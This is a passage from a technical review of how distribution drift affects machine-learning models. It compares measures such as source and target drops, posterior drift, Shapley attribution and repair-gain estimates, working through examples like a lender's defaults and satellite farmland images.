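| Judging product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 | +9.0 |
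| Assigning articles to newspaper sections, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 8.4 | +2.4 |

The old model improved on two of the tasks, but retraining would still have helped on both. Comparing the model only with its own past performance would not have revealed this. On the newspaper sections, the old model lost six points even though the task had become slightly easier, so the whole decline is due to the model's age. For capital letters, more than half of the small decline is due to harder data.

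The effect of a drift also depended on the model's pretraining. On the same tweets, the score of a network that started with random word representations fell from 21.8 to 10.1, while RoBERTa's rose by more than ten points. RoBERTa's pretraining texts overlapped in time with the test tweets, which might have helped it. Agarwal and Nenkova think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because an older model whose pretraining texts all predate the tweets did not deteriorate significantly either.

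### Harder data or a worse model?

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, carried out the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They studied shifts between domains, such as reviews of books and reviews of kitchen appliances, and not between times, but the arithmetic is the same. They define two drops in a model's score when it moves from a source domain to a target domain:

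source drop = score of the source model on the source − its score on the target,

target drop = score of a model trained on the target − score of the source model on the target.

The source drop corresponds to the loss change, and the target drop corresponds to the retraining gain. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty, which is the source model's score on source data minus the target model's score on target data. This restates the identity from the four drifts in terms of scores.

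In their illustration, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. The source drop, measured from the first model's score on A, is 15 for both shifts. The target drop, measured from the score of the model trained on the target domain, is 5 for B and −5 for C, so the model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C. This can happen if the target data are too hard to learn from. For example, a model trained on elementary mathematics might solve the warm-up problems in a graduate course, while a model trained only on the graduate problems might learn nothing.

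Researchers tested 21 models on seven language tasks, with more than 14,000 shifts from a source domain to a target domain. The source drop is how far a model's score falls between the source domain and the target domain. The target drop is how far its score on the target domain is below that of a model trained there. For models fine-tuned on the source domain, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts on most tasks. In many other cases the source drop was negative and the target drop positive, so the model scored higher on the target domain than on the source domain, but lower than a model trained on the target domain would have.

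They also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each pair of domains, and calculated its rank correlation with both drops. These are the results for the fine-tuned models:

| Task | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difference in difficulty and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
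| Sentiment about particular aspects | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarisation | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The divergence correlates more strongly with the target drop than with the source drop on every task, though on several tasks it correlates poorly with both. For models that only saw a few examples in their prompt, no correlation with either drop was above 0.26. The high figures in the last column arise partly because both quantities include the source model's score on its own domain.

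One reason the divergence predicts the source drop so badly is that it has the same value from A to B as from B to A, whereas the difference in difficulty changes sign. The two are therefore uncorrelated over all pairs taken in both directions. No symmetric distance can distinguish drift 3 from its reversal, although one lowers the error by 0.2 and the other raises it by 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues prefer the target drop if only one of the two is available, partly because it varied less between shifts. They note that the two drops have the same average when every domain serves as both source and target, because the differences in difficulty cancel out. These differences don't cancel in a stream, where the model always moves from earlier data to later data. If the data become steadily harder, the loss change will exceed the retraining gain in every period, and averaging over more periods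 won't remove the gap.

### Measuring adaptation over time

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, apply this reasoning to time. Let A(t,u) be the accuracy at time u of a model trained at time t. Their transfer ratio is

A(t,u) / A(u,u),

where the denominator is the accuracy of the same method after training on data from time u. They cap the ratio at 1, so cases in which the old model beats the new one do not show. For the four drifts the ratio is 1, 0.86, 1 and 1. It picks out the only drift after which retraining would reduce the error rate.

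They derive two measures from this ratio. The stability horizon is the largest number of time steps after training at which the ratio is still at or above a chosen threshold. The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over several future periods divided by the average accuracy of models trained in those periods.

One of their datasets contains portraits from American high school yearbooks from 1930 to 2013, to be classified as male or female. Around 1970, one method's accuracy was about 99% on the year of training but 77% on later years. The adaptation score was still close to 90%, which implies that retrained models would have reached only about 86% on those later years. So roughly 13 of the 22 points lost were due to harder data and nine to the model's age.

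The ratio also has weaknesses. If a retrained model would be right 99% of the time and the old one is right 90% of the time, the ratio is still 0.91, although the old model makes ten times as many errors. The ratio can also favour a method that learns less from new data. On satellite images, synaptic intelligence had a higher adaptation score than simple fine-tuning (80.1% compared with 75.9%), although fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on future images (27.1% compared with 26.8%). Fine-tuning had the lower score because its retrained models were more accurate, and the ratio divides by their accuracy.

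A third measure, the drift horizon, uses changes in accuracy instead of the ratio. It is the time at which a model's accumulated change in accuracy exceeds a threshold, where the change is the absolute difference from its accuracy at the time of training, beyond a small tolerance. Iovine and colleagues present it as part of a set that separates adaptation from difficulty, but it depends on both. It would treat drifts 2, 3 and 4 alike, even though one of them eliminates all errors.

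On the satellite images, the drift horizon was about six years for nearly every method, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit beyond which adaptation becomes ineffective. However, they could follow each model for at most six years, and they recorded a 7 if the model never crossed the threshold. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten training years were recorded as 7, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the follow-up period.

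## Which part of the distribution moved, and how much of the loss does it explain?

When drift has raised a model's loss, an analyst choosing a remedy needs to know which part of the distribution moved and how much of the loss change came from that part. If a new kind of customer has appeared, the business may need data on them. If existing customers now behave differently, the old labels are out of date. If a sensor has failed, an engineer should repair it.

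Take a lender with two kinds of borrower:

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers before | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of borrowers after | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of default before | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of default after | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, so its error rate is the overall default rate. That rate rises from 0.06 to 0.175, which increases the loss by 0.115.

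### Posterior drift and drift within each class

Total variation applies directly to P(X) and P(Y). For the lender, covariate drift is 0.3 and label drift is 0.115. P(Y|X) is harder to handle because it is a separate distribution for every input. In 2017, Webb and colleagues proposed averaging the distances over the inputs, with each input's average share in the two periods as its weight:

posterior drift = Σ_x ½(P_t(x) + P_u(x)) · TV(P_t(Y|x), P_u(Y|x)).

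The formula for drift of the inputs within each class swaps the two roles:

within-class input drift = Σ_y ½(P_t(y) + P_u(y)) · TV(P_t(X|y), P_u(X|y)).

Salaried borrowers have a weight of 0.65 and a distance of 0, because their default probability is constant. Self-employed borrowers have a weight of 0.35 and a distance of 0.2. The posterior drift is therefore 0.35 · 0.2 = 0.07. Using the old shares as weights would give 0.04, and using the new ones would give 0.10. The within-class input drift is 0.27.

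These figures don't add up to the total drift, because the distance between the joint distributions is 0.3, no more than the covariate drift alone. The formula for posterior drift also has an undefined term for any input that occurs in only one period, because that input has no label probabilities in the other.

Posterior drift also depends on which features the analyst records. If the lender recorded no features, P(Y|X) would be P(Y), and the posterior drift would be 0.115. Recording whether each borrower is self-employed lowers it to 0.07, because part of the apparent change in risk came from a change in the mix of borrowers.

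### Drift maps

A drift map shows such measures for single features and small groups of features. Webb and colleagues plot the measures as lines over time or, to compare two fixed periods, as a heat map with one cell for each pair of features.

Their map of the Australian electricity data shows that three of the five features produce the jump in covariate drift on 2 May 1997, when the trial market between the states opened: the Victorian price, Victorian demand and the power transferred between the states. All three had been constant until then. The price and demand in New South Wales drift about as much as before. Within-class input drift follows almost the same curve as covariate drift, so the inputs changed in a similar way for both labels.

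Label drift stays low. The label records whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours, so high label drift would require a month of mostly rising prices followed by a month of mostly falling ones. The relation between the features and the label, P(Y|X), may also have changed when the market opened. A stable label frequency is little evidence either way, and the published maps of these data do not include posterior drift.

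The satellite data show all the parts together. Webb and colleagues compared images of French farmland from 5 May and 29 November 2013. Each pixel has ten features: seven spectral bands and three indices, for vegetation, water and brightness. Its label is the land use for the whole year.

| Part of the distribution | Drift from May to November |
|---|---|
| Inputs, P(X) | 0.68 |
| Inputs within each class, P(X\|Y) | 0.76 |
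| Labels, P(Y) | 0.00 |
| Labels given the inputs, P(Y\|X) | 0.48 |

The posterior drift is large even though no field changed its label. In May, wheat and rapeseed are green and reflect near-infrared light. By late November, farmers have harvested most crops, so the near-infrared band drifts more than any other single feature. Maize grows after May and farmers harvest it before November, so its fields look like bare soil on both dates and barely drift on the vegetation and water indices. A pixel that looks like bare soil is therefore stronger evidence of maize in May than in November, when harvested wheat fields look similar.

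Webb and colleagues argue more generally that P(Y|X) must change whenever P(X) changes and P(Y) does not, but this is false. If every input has the same label probabilities, for instance, the mix of inputs can change without affecting P(Y) or P(Y|X). The evidence for posterior drift in the satellite data is the measured 0.48, part of which may be sampling error, since ten features with five bins each have millions of combinations.

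The heat maps, unlike these totals, show that the vegetation and water indices drifted little on their own but a great deal in combination with most other features. This can happen when the relation between features changes, as in the earlier example of two features whose correlation fell while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Posterior drift was likewise low given any single satellite feature but reached 0.34 given some pairs.

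Measuring drift in pairs of features has limits too. Ten features make 45 pairs, but 100 features make 4,950, which is too many to inspect by eye. A change that involves three features at once can also leave the distribution of every pair unchanged. In the journal version, Webb and colleagues add that the type of drift can change over time, so a map of past drift can't determine how useful old data will be in future.

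### Weighting drift by feature importance

None of these measures depends on the model, so a feature that the model ignores counts as much as one that it relies on. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, therefore weight each feature's drift by its importance to the model:

S = Σ_i w_i · s_i,

where s_i is the drift of feature i, from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or a normalised Wasserstein distance, and the importances w_i add up to 1. They tested the score on a year of encrypted internet traffic, which a model had to sort by the service that produced it. One copy of the model was never retrained, and another was retrained after each alarm.

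| | Alarms | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no retraining | 335 | 0.546 |
| Importance weights, no retraining | 191 | 0.546 |
| Equal weights, retraining | 28 | 0.856 |
| Importance weights, retraining | 33 | 0.857 |

Without retraining, the importance weights cut the number of alarms by 43%. This is not clearly an improvement, because a change in the monitoring infrastructure in March had made the original model unusable, so an alarm was justified on most later days. With retraining, the weights made almost no difference to the F1 score. Soukup and colleagues also report that the drift score could stay low while the F1 score fell, as happened between May and July.

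They also used the score to look for unstable classes. After they removed the 28 classes that drifted most often, the average F1 score with retraining rose to 0.91. Part of this gain may have come from the easier task, and part from more frequent retraining, because the reduced dataset triggered 53 alarms.

A weighted average of single-feature drifts cannot detect posterior drift or changes in how features relate to each other. On the stream with two inputs, a and b, it would detect only one of the four drifts, and that one left the error rate unchanged. A feature's importance measures how much the model uses it, not whether the feature has moved towards inputs on which the model performs poorly.

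The importances come from old data. Three features in the electricity data were constant before May 1997, so a model trained on that period could learn nothing from them. Their weights would be zero, and S would leave out most of the jump. This is harmless for the old model's predictions, which do not depend on those features. But a retrained model might use them, and S does not show whether they would help.

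### Dividing the loss change by reweighting

To attribute loss to the parts of a drift, an analyst has to ask what the loss would have been if only one part had changed. Let r_t(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old label probabilities, and r_u(x) its expected loss under the new ones. The total loss is Σ P_t(x) · r_t(x) before the drift and Σ P_u(x) · r_u(x) after it. Adding and subtracting the loss for new inputs with old label probabilities, Σ P_u(x) · r_t(x), gives

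loss change = Σ_x (P_u(x) − P_t(x)) · r_t(x) + Σ_x P_u(x) · (r_u(x) − r_t(x)).

The left sum is the covariate term and the right sum is the posterior term. Weighting each old record by P_u(x)/P_t(x) lets us estimate the loss on the mixed population of new inputs and old label probabilities, which is never observed. For the lender, each old salaried borrower counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 borrowers and each old self-employed borrower as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 0.075, so the covariate term is 0.075 − 0.06 = 0.015 and the posterior term is 0.175 − 0.075 = 0.100.

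In the derivation, the inputs change before the label probabilities. If the label probabilities change first, the intermediate error rate is 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.10, so the posterior term is 0.040 and the covariate term is 0.075. Posterior drift therefore explains 87% of the loss change if the inputs change first and 35% if the label probabilities do, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. The two posterior terms differ by 0.06 because the changes interact. Self-employed borrowers became both more common and riskier, and each change increases the loss added by the other.

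Reweighting also requires overlap between the two input distributions. If the lender had no student borrowers before and now accepts them, no weighting of the old records can represent them, and nobody can tell whether their default probability has changed. Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If students made up 0.1% of the old borrowers and now make up 20%, each old student gets a weight of 200, and in a sample of 1,000 old records the students' part of the estimate depends on about one person.

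### Comparing on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the effect of posterior drift only on inputs that are common in both periods. They define a shared input distribution,

S(x) ∝ P_t(x) · P_u(x) / (P_t(x) + P_u(x)),

which gives little probability to any input that is rare in either period. The loss change is then the sum of three differences:

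- the change from the old inputs to the shared inputs, under the old label probabilities,
- the change from the old to the new label probabilities, on the shared inputs,
- the change from the shared inputs to the new inputs, under the new label probabilities.

For the lender, the shared distribution is 68% salaried and 32% self-employed, and the three differences are 0.006, 0.063 and 0.046. To estimate them from data, Cai and colleagues proceed as follows:

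1. Train a classifier to predict from the inputs alone whether a record is old or new.
2. Weight each old record by the predicted probability that it is new, and each new record by the predicted probability that it is old. If the samples differ in size, correct the probabilities for this.
3. Compute the model's weighted average loss on the old records and on the new ones.
4. Subtract these averages from each other and from the ordinary losses to get the three differences.

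Before the weights are scaled to a common total, each one is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, whereas the ratio P_u(x)/P_t(x) has no upper limit. The method needs labels from both periods, but only enough from the new period to evaluate a model, not to train one. It also needs a classifier that gives accurate probabilities, and at least some overlap between the two distributions of x.

The result depends on how the shared distribution is chosen. Making it proportional to the smaller of P_t(x) and P_u(x) would lower the lender's posterior term from 0.063 to 0.057. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on this choice. They call the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary. New students would fall outside the shared distribution, so any loss on them would count as covariate drift.

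They also tested whether the terms help in choosing a remedy. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Using their method, they attributed much of the decline to posterior drift. When they added data on education, the model's accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. The posterior drift came from a missing feature, as it did with the lender's unrecorded types of employment.

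In another test, the team trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed most of the decline in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, the method attributed more of the decline to the shift from the training inputs to inputs shared by both distributions. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The team created these shifts and knew the right remedy in advance, so the tests show that the method can recover a known cause, but they don't show how often it would find an unknown one.

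The split of the loss between covariate and posterior drift can also depend on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues examined land-use classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 and later. One was a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy to drift in its features but more to drift in the labels given those features, and it did no better overall. A small distance between old and new embeddings can therefore mean that the network has turned covariate drift into posterior drift.

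### Averaging over all orders

Another way to handle the order of replacement is to average over all possible orders. In game theory, the Shapley value does this to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average rise in earnings when that member joins, taken over every order in which the group could form. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the Shapley value to a change in loss, with the changing distributions as the members. They estimate the loss under each combination of old and new distributions by reweighting old records.

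With only P(X) and P(Y|X), there are two orders in which to change them. Averaging over both orders, the lender's covariate share is (0.015 + 0.075)/2 = 0.045, and the posterior share is (0.100 + 0.040)/2 = 0.070.

| Method | Covariate part | Posterior part |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change first | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| Label probabilities change first | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| Shared inputs | 0.052 | 0.063 |
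| Shapley average | 0.045 | 0.070 |

The Shapley share of posterior drift equals Σ ½(P_t(x) + P_u(x)) · (r_u(x) − r_t(x)), which uses the same weights as Webb and colleagues' formula for posterior drift. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its change on any input is at most the total variation distance between the old and new label probabilities for that input, so the size of this share can't exceed the posterior drift. The lender's model reaches this limit because it predicts "repays" for everyone and the default probabilities only rise. For a similar reason, the covariate share can't exceed the covariate drift.

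The Shapley shares add up to the change in loss. A distribution that did not change gets a share of zero, and swapping the two periods reverses the sign of every share. A share can be negative if that part of the drift lowered the loss.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) had already used Shapley values to attribute a change in the distribution itself, measured for example by KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues use a linear model to show why this can't replace an attribution of loss. Suppose the label equals the input on average, the model predicts the input, and the input's standard deviation is 1. If the input's mean moves from 0 to 2, the KL divergence is 2, but the squared loss stays the same.

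Now suppose the label also becomes 1.5 times the input on average. The squared loss rises by 1.25, with 0.5 attributed to covariate drift and 0.75 to posterior drift. Covariate drift is harmless alone, but it receives a share because it moves the data to larger inputs, where the new slope causes larger errors. Zhang and colleagues consider this attribution desirable. However, covariate drift adds nothing to the loss under the old slope and 1.0 under the new one, so the 0.5 does not measure its effect in either case.

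The method can also split the distribution into more parts than P(X) and P(Y|X). It starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and gives each variable its own distribution conditional on its causes. If a disease (Y) becomes more common but its symptoms (X) stay the same, the method attributes the whole change in loss to P(Y) when the graph shows the disease causing the symptoms. If the arrow is reversed, the method divides the change between P(X) and P(Y|X), because both have changed. Data alone generally can't show which graph is right.

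Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the graph, that the data include every variable in it, and that its distributions can change independently. They also assume that every value in the new data occurred in the old data. A graph with k distributions requires evaluating 2^k mixtures, so large graphs require approximations.

One case study trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the American Midwest and tested it in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the Midwestern data to create a known shift in age. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The attribution pointed to a useful remedy but did not forecast the gain, since retraining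 changes the model as well as its data. With only 250 Southern records available, this remedy worked better than retraining on the Southern data alone or on both datasets merged.

In a second study, on tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to a change in P(X). The overlap assumption is harder to defend for images. If a classifier can nearly always identify the hospital an image came from, very few old images resemble the new ones, and the estimate depends on those few.

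### Separating label frequencies from errors within classes

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, split a change by label instead of by input. With two classes, common measures of performance depend on three quantities: the share π of positive cases, the recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds) and the specificity (the share of negative cases that it classifies correctly). Accuracy, for example, is π · recall + (1 − π) · specificity. The change in a measure M is then approximately

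ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂recall) · Δrecall + (∂M/∂specificity) · Δspecificity + (∂M/∂π) · Δπ,

with the derivatives taken midway between the old and new values. The last part is the prior term, which is due to label frequencies, and the rest is the concept term.

When this split is applied to the lender, the concept term is zero and label drift explains the entire loss change, because a model that always predicts repayment has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1 in both periods if default is the positive class. Every split by inputs, however, assigned at least a third of the change to posterior drift. Both answers are arithmetically correct, but the prior term represents pure label drift only if P(X|Y) is constant, and here it isn't. An analyst who attributed the change only to label frequencies would miss that the self-employed had become three times as likely to default.

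The approximation is exact for accuracy but not for the F1 score, which can fall sharply when positives become rare even if the model is as good as before. In simulations by Prati and de Faria that started with π at 0.5, the approximation's error was 0.9% of the change in the F1 score when π fell to 0.4 and 38% when it fell to 0.05. Adding the terms over many small steps reduced the error to 3–5% for large shifts. When label frequencies and error rates both changed, the answer again depended on the order of the changes, and the estimate fell between the answers for the two orders.

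They used the split to sort alarms from a monitor of the F1 score by cause. At a medium memory length, the split correctly classified 93% of the alarms that came from a change in label frequencies and 86% of those that came from a change in the model's error rates. This test used two classes, a fixed classifier, an abrupt change in π and complete labels. With more than two classes, a class's specificity can change just because the mix of the other classes changes. They therefore recommend tracking how the model classifies the members of each true class.

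Late labels can distort the split. In one simulated stream, labels for positive cases arrived after 60 steps and those for negative cases after 5. Recall computed from the labels that had arrived was 0.86, but true recall was 0.71. Such an error would enter the concept term and look like a change in the model's performance. Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled record using the model's own class probabilities, calibrated to match observed frequencies, until the true label arrives. On a stream of credit card payments with delayed and partly missing labels, this reduced the average error in recall from 0.42 to 0.14. They did not test the attribution itself on delayed labels.

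Their experiments also bear on whether the path of a drift matters. They used an artificial stream whose labels depend on a threshold, moved the threshold from 8 to 4 in different ways, and followed a classifier that never updated. Over 200 runs, its specificity fell on average by 0.262 after an abrupt drift, 0.253 after a gradual one and 0.251 after an incremental one. These differences are within one standard deviation, as the definition of loss change implies, since a fixed model's loss depends only on the current distribution. The path can still affect the total loss during the transition, and it can matter for a model that keeps learning. When the old threshold kept returning, specificity fell by only 0.112, because the old threshold applied during parts of the test period.

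### What would a repair gain?

For an engineer, the practical question is how much performance would improve after repairing a particular fault. Leest and colleagues, whose music service had to tell inactive subscribers from a failed join between database tables, developed a way to estimate this before current labels arrive:

1. Use records kept by the data pipeline to identify the fault, such as the share of failed joins or the age of a stored summary.
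2. Reproduce the fault on old labelled data. If a join now fails for half of the records, blank out the same features in half of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records to match the current population, using only features that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on these data with the fault and again without it. The difference in performance is the repair gain.

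All other known faults stay in place in both runs. The repair gain is therefore the loss a fault contributes when it is added last, so the gains from separate repairs need not add up to the total loss change. In the lender's case, restoring the old default probabilities would lower the error rate by 0.100, and restoring the old mix of borrowers would lower it by 0.075. These gains sum to 0.175, which exceeds the loss change of 0.115.

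Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about subscribers, trip durations and loans, using faults they had inserted. For missing data in the subscriber task, the estimated gain was off by an average of 1.6 points on an F1 scale of 0 to 100. The average error was 2.4 points when they reproduced the fault without reweighting, and 3.3 when they assumed no gain. Reweighting lowered the average error for every combination of dataset, fault type and measure that they report.

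The method assumes that engineers have identified the fault correctly and can reproduce it. It also assumes that, among records with the same unaffected features, the distribution of everything else has not changed. When the team combined four faults, the fewer faults the method accounted for, the less accurate its estimates were.

In a 12-week simulation of the music service, where labels arrive after 37 days, the size of a change could be a poor guide to how much it harmed the model. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units in the billing data was the best repair, but it looked slightly harmful when its effect was estimated without reweighting. In week 12, updating an old summary of listening activity would have lowered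 the F1 score, because the drop in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

The estimates of current performance missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The decline occurred even without the inserted faults. Its cause is unknown, but reweighting old records can't reproduce a change in how likely similar subscribers are to leave.

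## Do larger measured drifts go with larger losses in experiments?

In theory, a large drift can leave a model's error rate unchanged, but a small one cannot raise it by much. Experiments can measure how closely drift and loss are related in practice. The easiest to interpret use artificial streams, because the researchers choose the size of the drift and know the right answers before and after it.

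### Drifts of a chosen size

Webb and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2015 to test their measure of drift magnitude. The inputs have five features with three possible values each, which makes 243 combinations. Each combination has a single label, picked at random from three, so a perfect model makes no errors. They generated 100 streams of 300,000 points, with a single abrupt drift after point 100,000, and ran 13 stream learners on them.

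To create posterior drift, they left the inputs unchanged and gave new labels to a random selection of the combinations. The magnitude is the share of combinations with a new label, so at a magnitude of 0.5, about 121 of the 243 combinations get new labels. When each combination has one fixed label, this share equals the class severity of Minku and colleagues. For all 13 learners, a larger magnitude produced a larger immediate jump in the error rate.

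The experiment's design almost guarantees this result. A model that had learned every label would suddenly be wrong on exactly the combinations whose labels changed. After a drift of magnitude 0.5, these make up half of the data on average. In a single stream the share could easily be 42% or 58%, because some combinations are much more common than others, but the published curves average over all 100 streams.

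The later results depended on the learner. Several learners were Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as data arrive and split a branch once there is enough data to conclude that the split helps.

| Learners | Recovery from posterior drift |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and OzaBoost | slower after larger drifts |
| Three kinds of Hoeffding tree, and OzaBag | equally fast after drifts of any size |
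| Seven others, which detect drift or favour recently accurate models | no consistent order |

One of the seven, a drift detector called EDDM, recovered much faster from a drift of magnitude 1.0 than from one of 0.75 or 0.5. Webb and colleagues did not try to explain this. A plausible reason is that a drift that changes every label triggers the detector at once and the learner starts afresh, whereas after a smaller drift it keeps a partly outdated model for longer. The total number of errors after a drift depends on both how much the error rate jumps and how long recovery takes, so for a learner like this one the largest drift may not cause the most errors.

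### How a larger drift can lower the error

For covariate drift, Webb and colleagues changed how often each combination of input values occurs but kept its label. The immediate jump in error again grew with the drift's magnitude. Four learners, three of them based on naive Bayes, never returned to the error they would have had without drift. One kind of Hoeffding tree recovered equally fast from drifts of any size. The other eight learners ended the stream with lower error after larger drifts.

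Rare combinations explain this. Suppose a tree needs about 100 examples of a combination to learn its label. A combination that makes up 0.02% of the data appears only 60 times in 300,000 points, so on a stream without drift the tree still hasn't learned it by the end. If a drift raises its share to 0.2%, the tree gets 100 examples within 50,000 points. Another combination may become rare at the same time, but if it was common before the drift, the tree has already learned its label. The tree therefore learns from a wider range of inputs with drift than without it, though its error rises temporarily while combinations it has not yet learned are suddenly common.

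The team checked the effect in a longer experiment with an ordinary Hoeffding tree, using 1,000 pairs of streams with 1.1 million points per stream. In each pair, one stream was stable and the other had a drift of magnitude 0.7. From about point 156,000, the tree had lower error on the drifting stream more often than on the stable one. At the end, error was lower on the drifting stream in 126 pairs, lower on the stable stream in 75, and tied in 799. A difference of this size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0001), but by then most of the trees could not improve any further.

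There is a problem with the covariate magnitudes, however. Webb and colleagues describe them as Hellinger distances, but the formula in their paper is

(1/√2) · √(Σ_x (P_u(x) − P_t(x))²).

A Hellinger distance has the square roots of the two probabilities inside the brackets, as their formula for posterior drift does. The printed formula omits the square roots, so it gives the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, divided by √2. If 100 equally common combinations disappear and 100 others replace them, the Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum, but the printed formula gives 0.1.

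The explanation of the surprising result depends on which formula the team used. Two input distributions generated independently by the paper's method typically have a Hellinger distance of about 0.7, while the printed formula typically gives less than 0.2. For the printed formula to give 0.7, the new distribution would have to put nearly all the data into a single combination, which would make the task so trivial that any tree would soon have a very low error. The team searched for suitable distributions by random sampling, which would easily find a Hellinger distance of 0.7 but hardly ever a value of 0.7 by the printed formula. The printed formula is therefore probably a misprint, and the explanation by rare combinations stands.

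Webb and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the task favours trees because solving it requires a complete map from combinations to labels. Even so, the experiment shows that the same drift can have opposite effects on two learners, and on one learner at two times.

### Corrupted images

Researchers can control the shift in real images by corrupting them. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and versions of it with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. They measured the distance between each corrupted set and the training images in the features that the network computes.

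They argue that distance is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In one example, the Fréchet distance rose only from 223.4 to 224.0 between two corrupted sets, but the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 61% to 47%. In another, which used MMD, the distance rose from 87.6 to 88.4 and accuracy fell from 67% to 48%.

In their own results over all the corrupted sets, however, the Fréchet distance ranked the sets by error almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 over three networks. Both findings can be true, because a distance may separate mild corruption from severe corruption very well and still leave an uncertainty of 14 percentage points about any particular set. An analyst could use it to predict which of several datasets will have the highest error, but not to guarantee an accuracy of 60%.

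Xie and colleagues propose a different score. It groups the new images by the model's predicted label and measures how far apart the groups lie in the network's features, without comparing the new data with the old. If the groups overlap, the model is probably confusing the classes. For each score, the table shows the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit explains, averaged over the three networks. The confidence threshold is Garg and colleagues' method.

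| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| Confidence threshold | 93% | 95% | 69% |
| Separation of predicted classes | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The separation score did best on all three datasets. The confidence threshold did better than the distance on two of them but clearly worse on the third, so looking at the model's output is not always better than looking at its inputs.

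All three scores do well in large part because of the kind of shift. Every corrupted set contains the same pictures with the same labels in the same proportions. Corruption removes information, so it almost always makes the task harder, and more of it both moves the images further and makes them harder to recognise. A distance doesn't show whether a shift made the task harder or easier. That matters little here, but natural drift can also make the data easier.

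### Text domains and hospitals

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tested distances on natural differences between collections of text. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, on one domain and recorded how far its performance fell on another. Their three tasks were to identify parts of speech, to find names and to judge sentiment. Over 130 combinations of training and test domain, they calculated how 12 measures correlated with the fall. These are some of the results:

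| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein distance of embeddings | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD of embeddings, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD of embeddings, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
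| Cosine distance of embeddings | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Even the best measures left much of the variation in the performance drop unexplained, since a correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of it and one of 0.72 for about half. On the name-finding task, changing only the kernel of MMD moved it from last place, just behind cosine distance, to first. Comparing word frequencies takes little computation and worked about as well as comparing embeddings. Cosine distance is popular but was nearly useless on two of the tasks.

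Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from the domains. When they checked whether texts cluster by dataset, they found that the datasets overlapped heavily, so a shift from one dataset to another was often not a clean change of domain. They also had no labels from the new domain, so they assumed without checking that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Most of the measures are also symmetric, so they can't be used to tell which of two domains is harder, a problem that the experiments of Calderon and colleagues shared.

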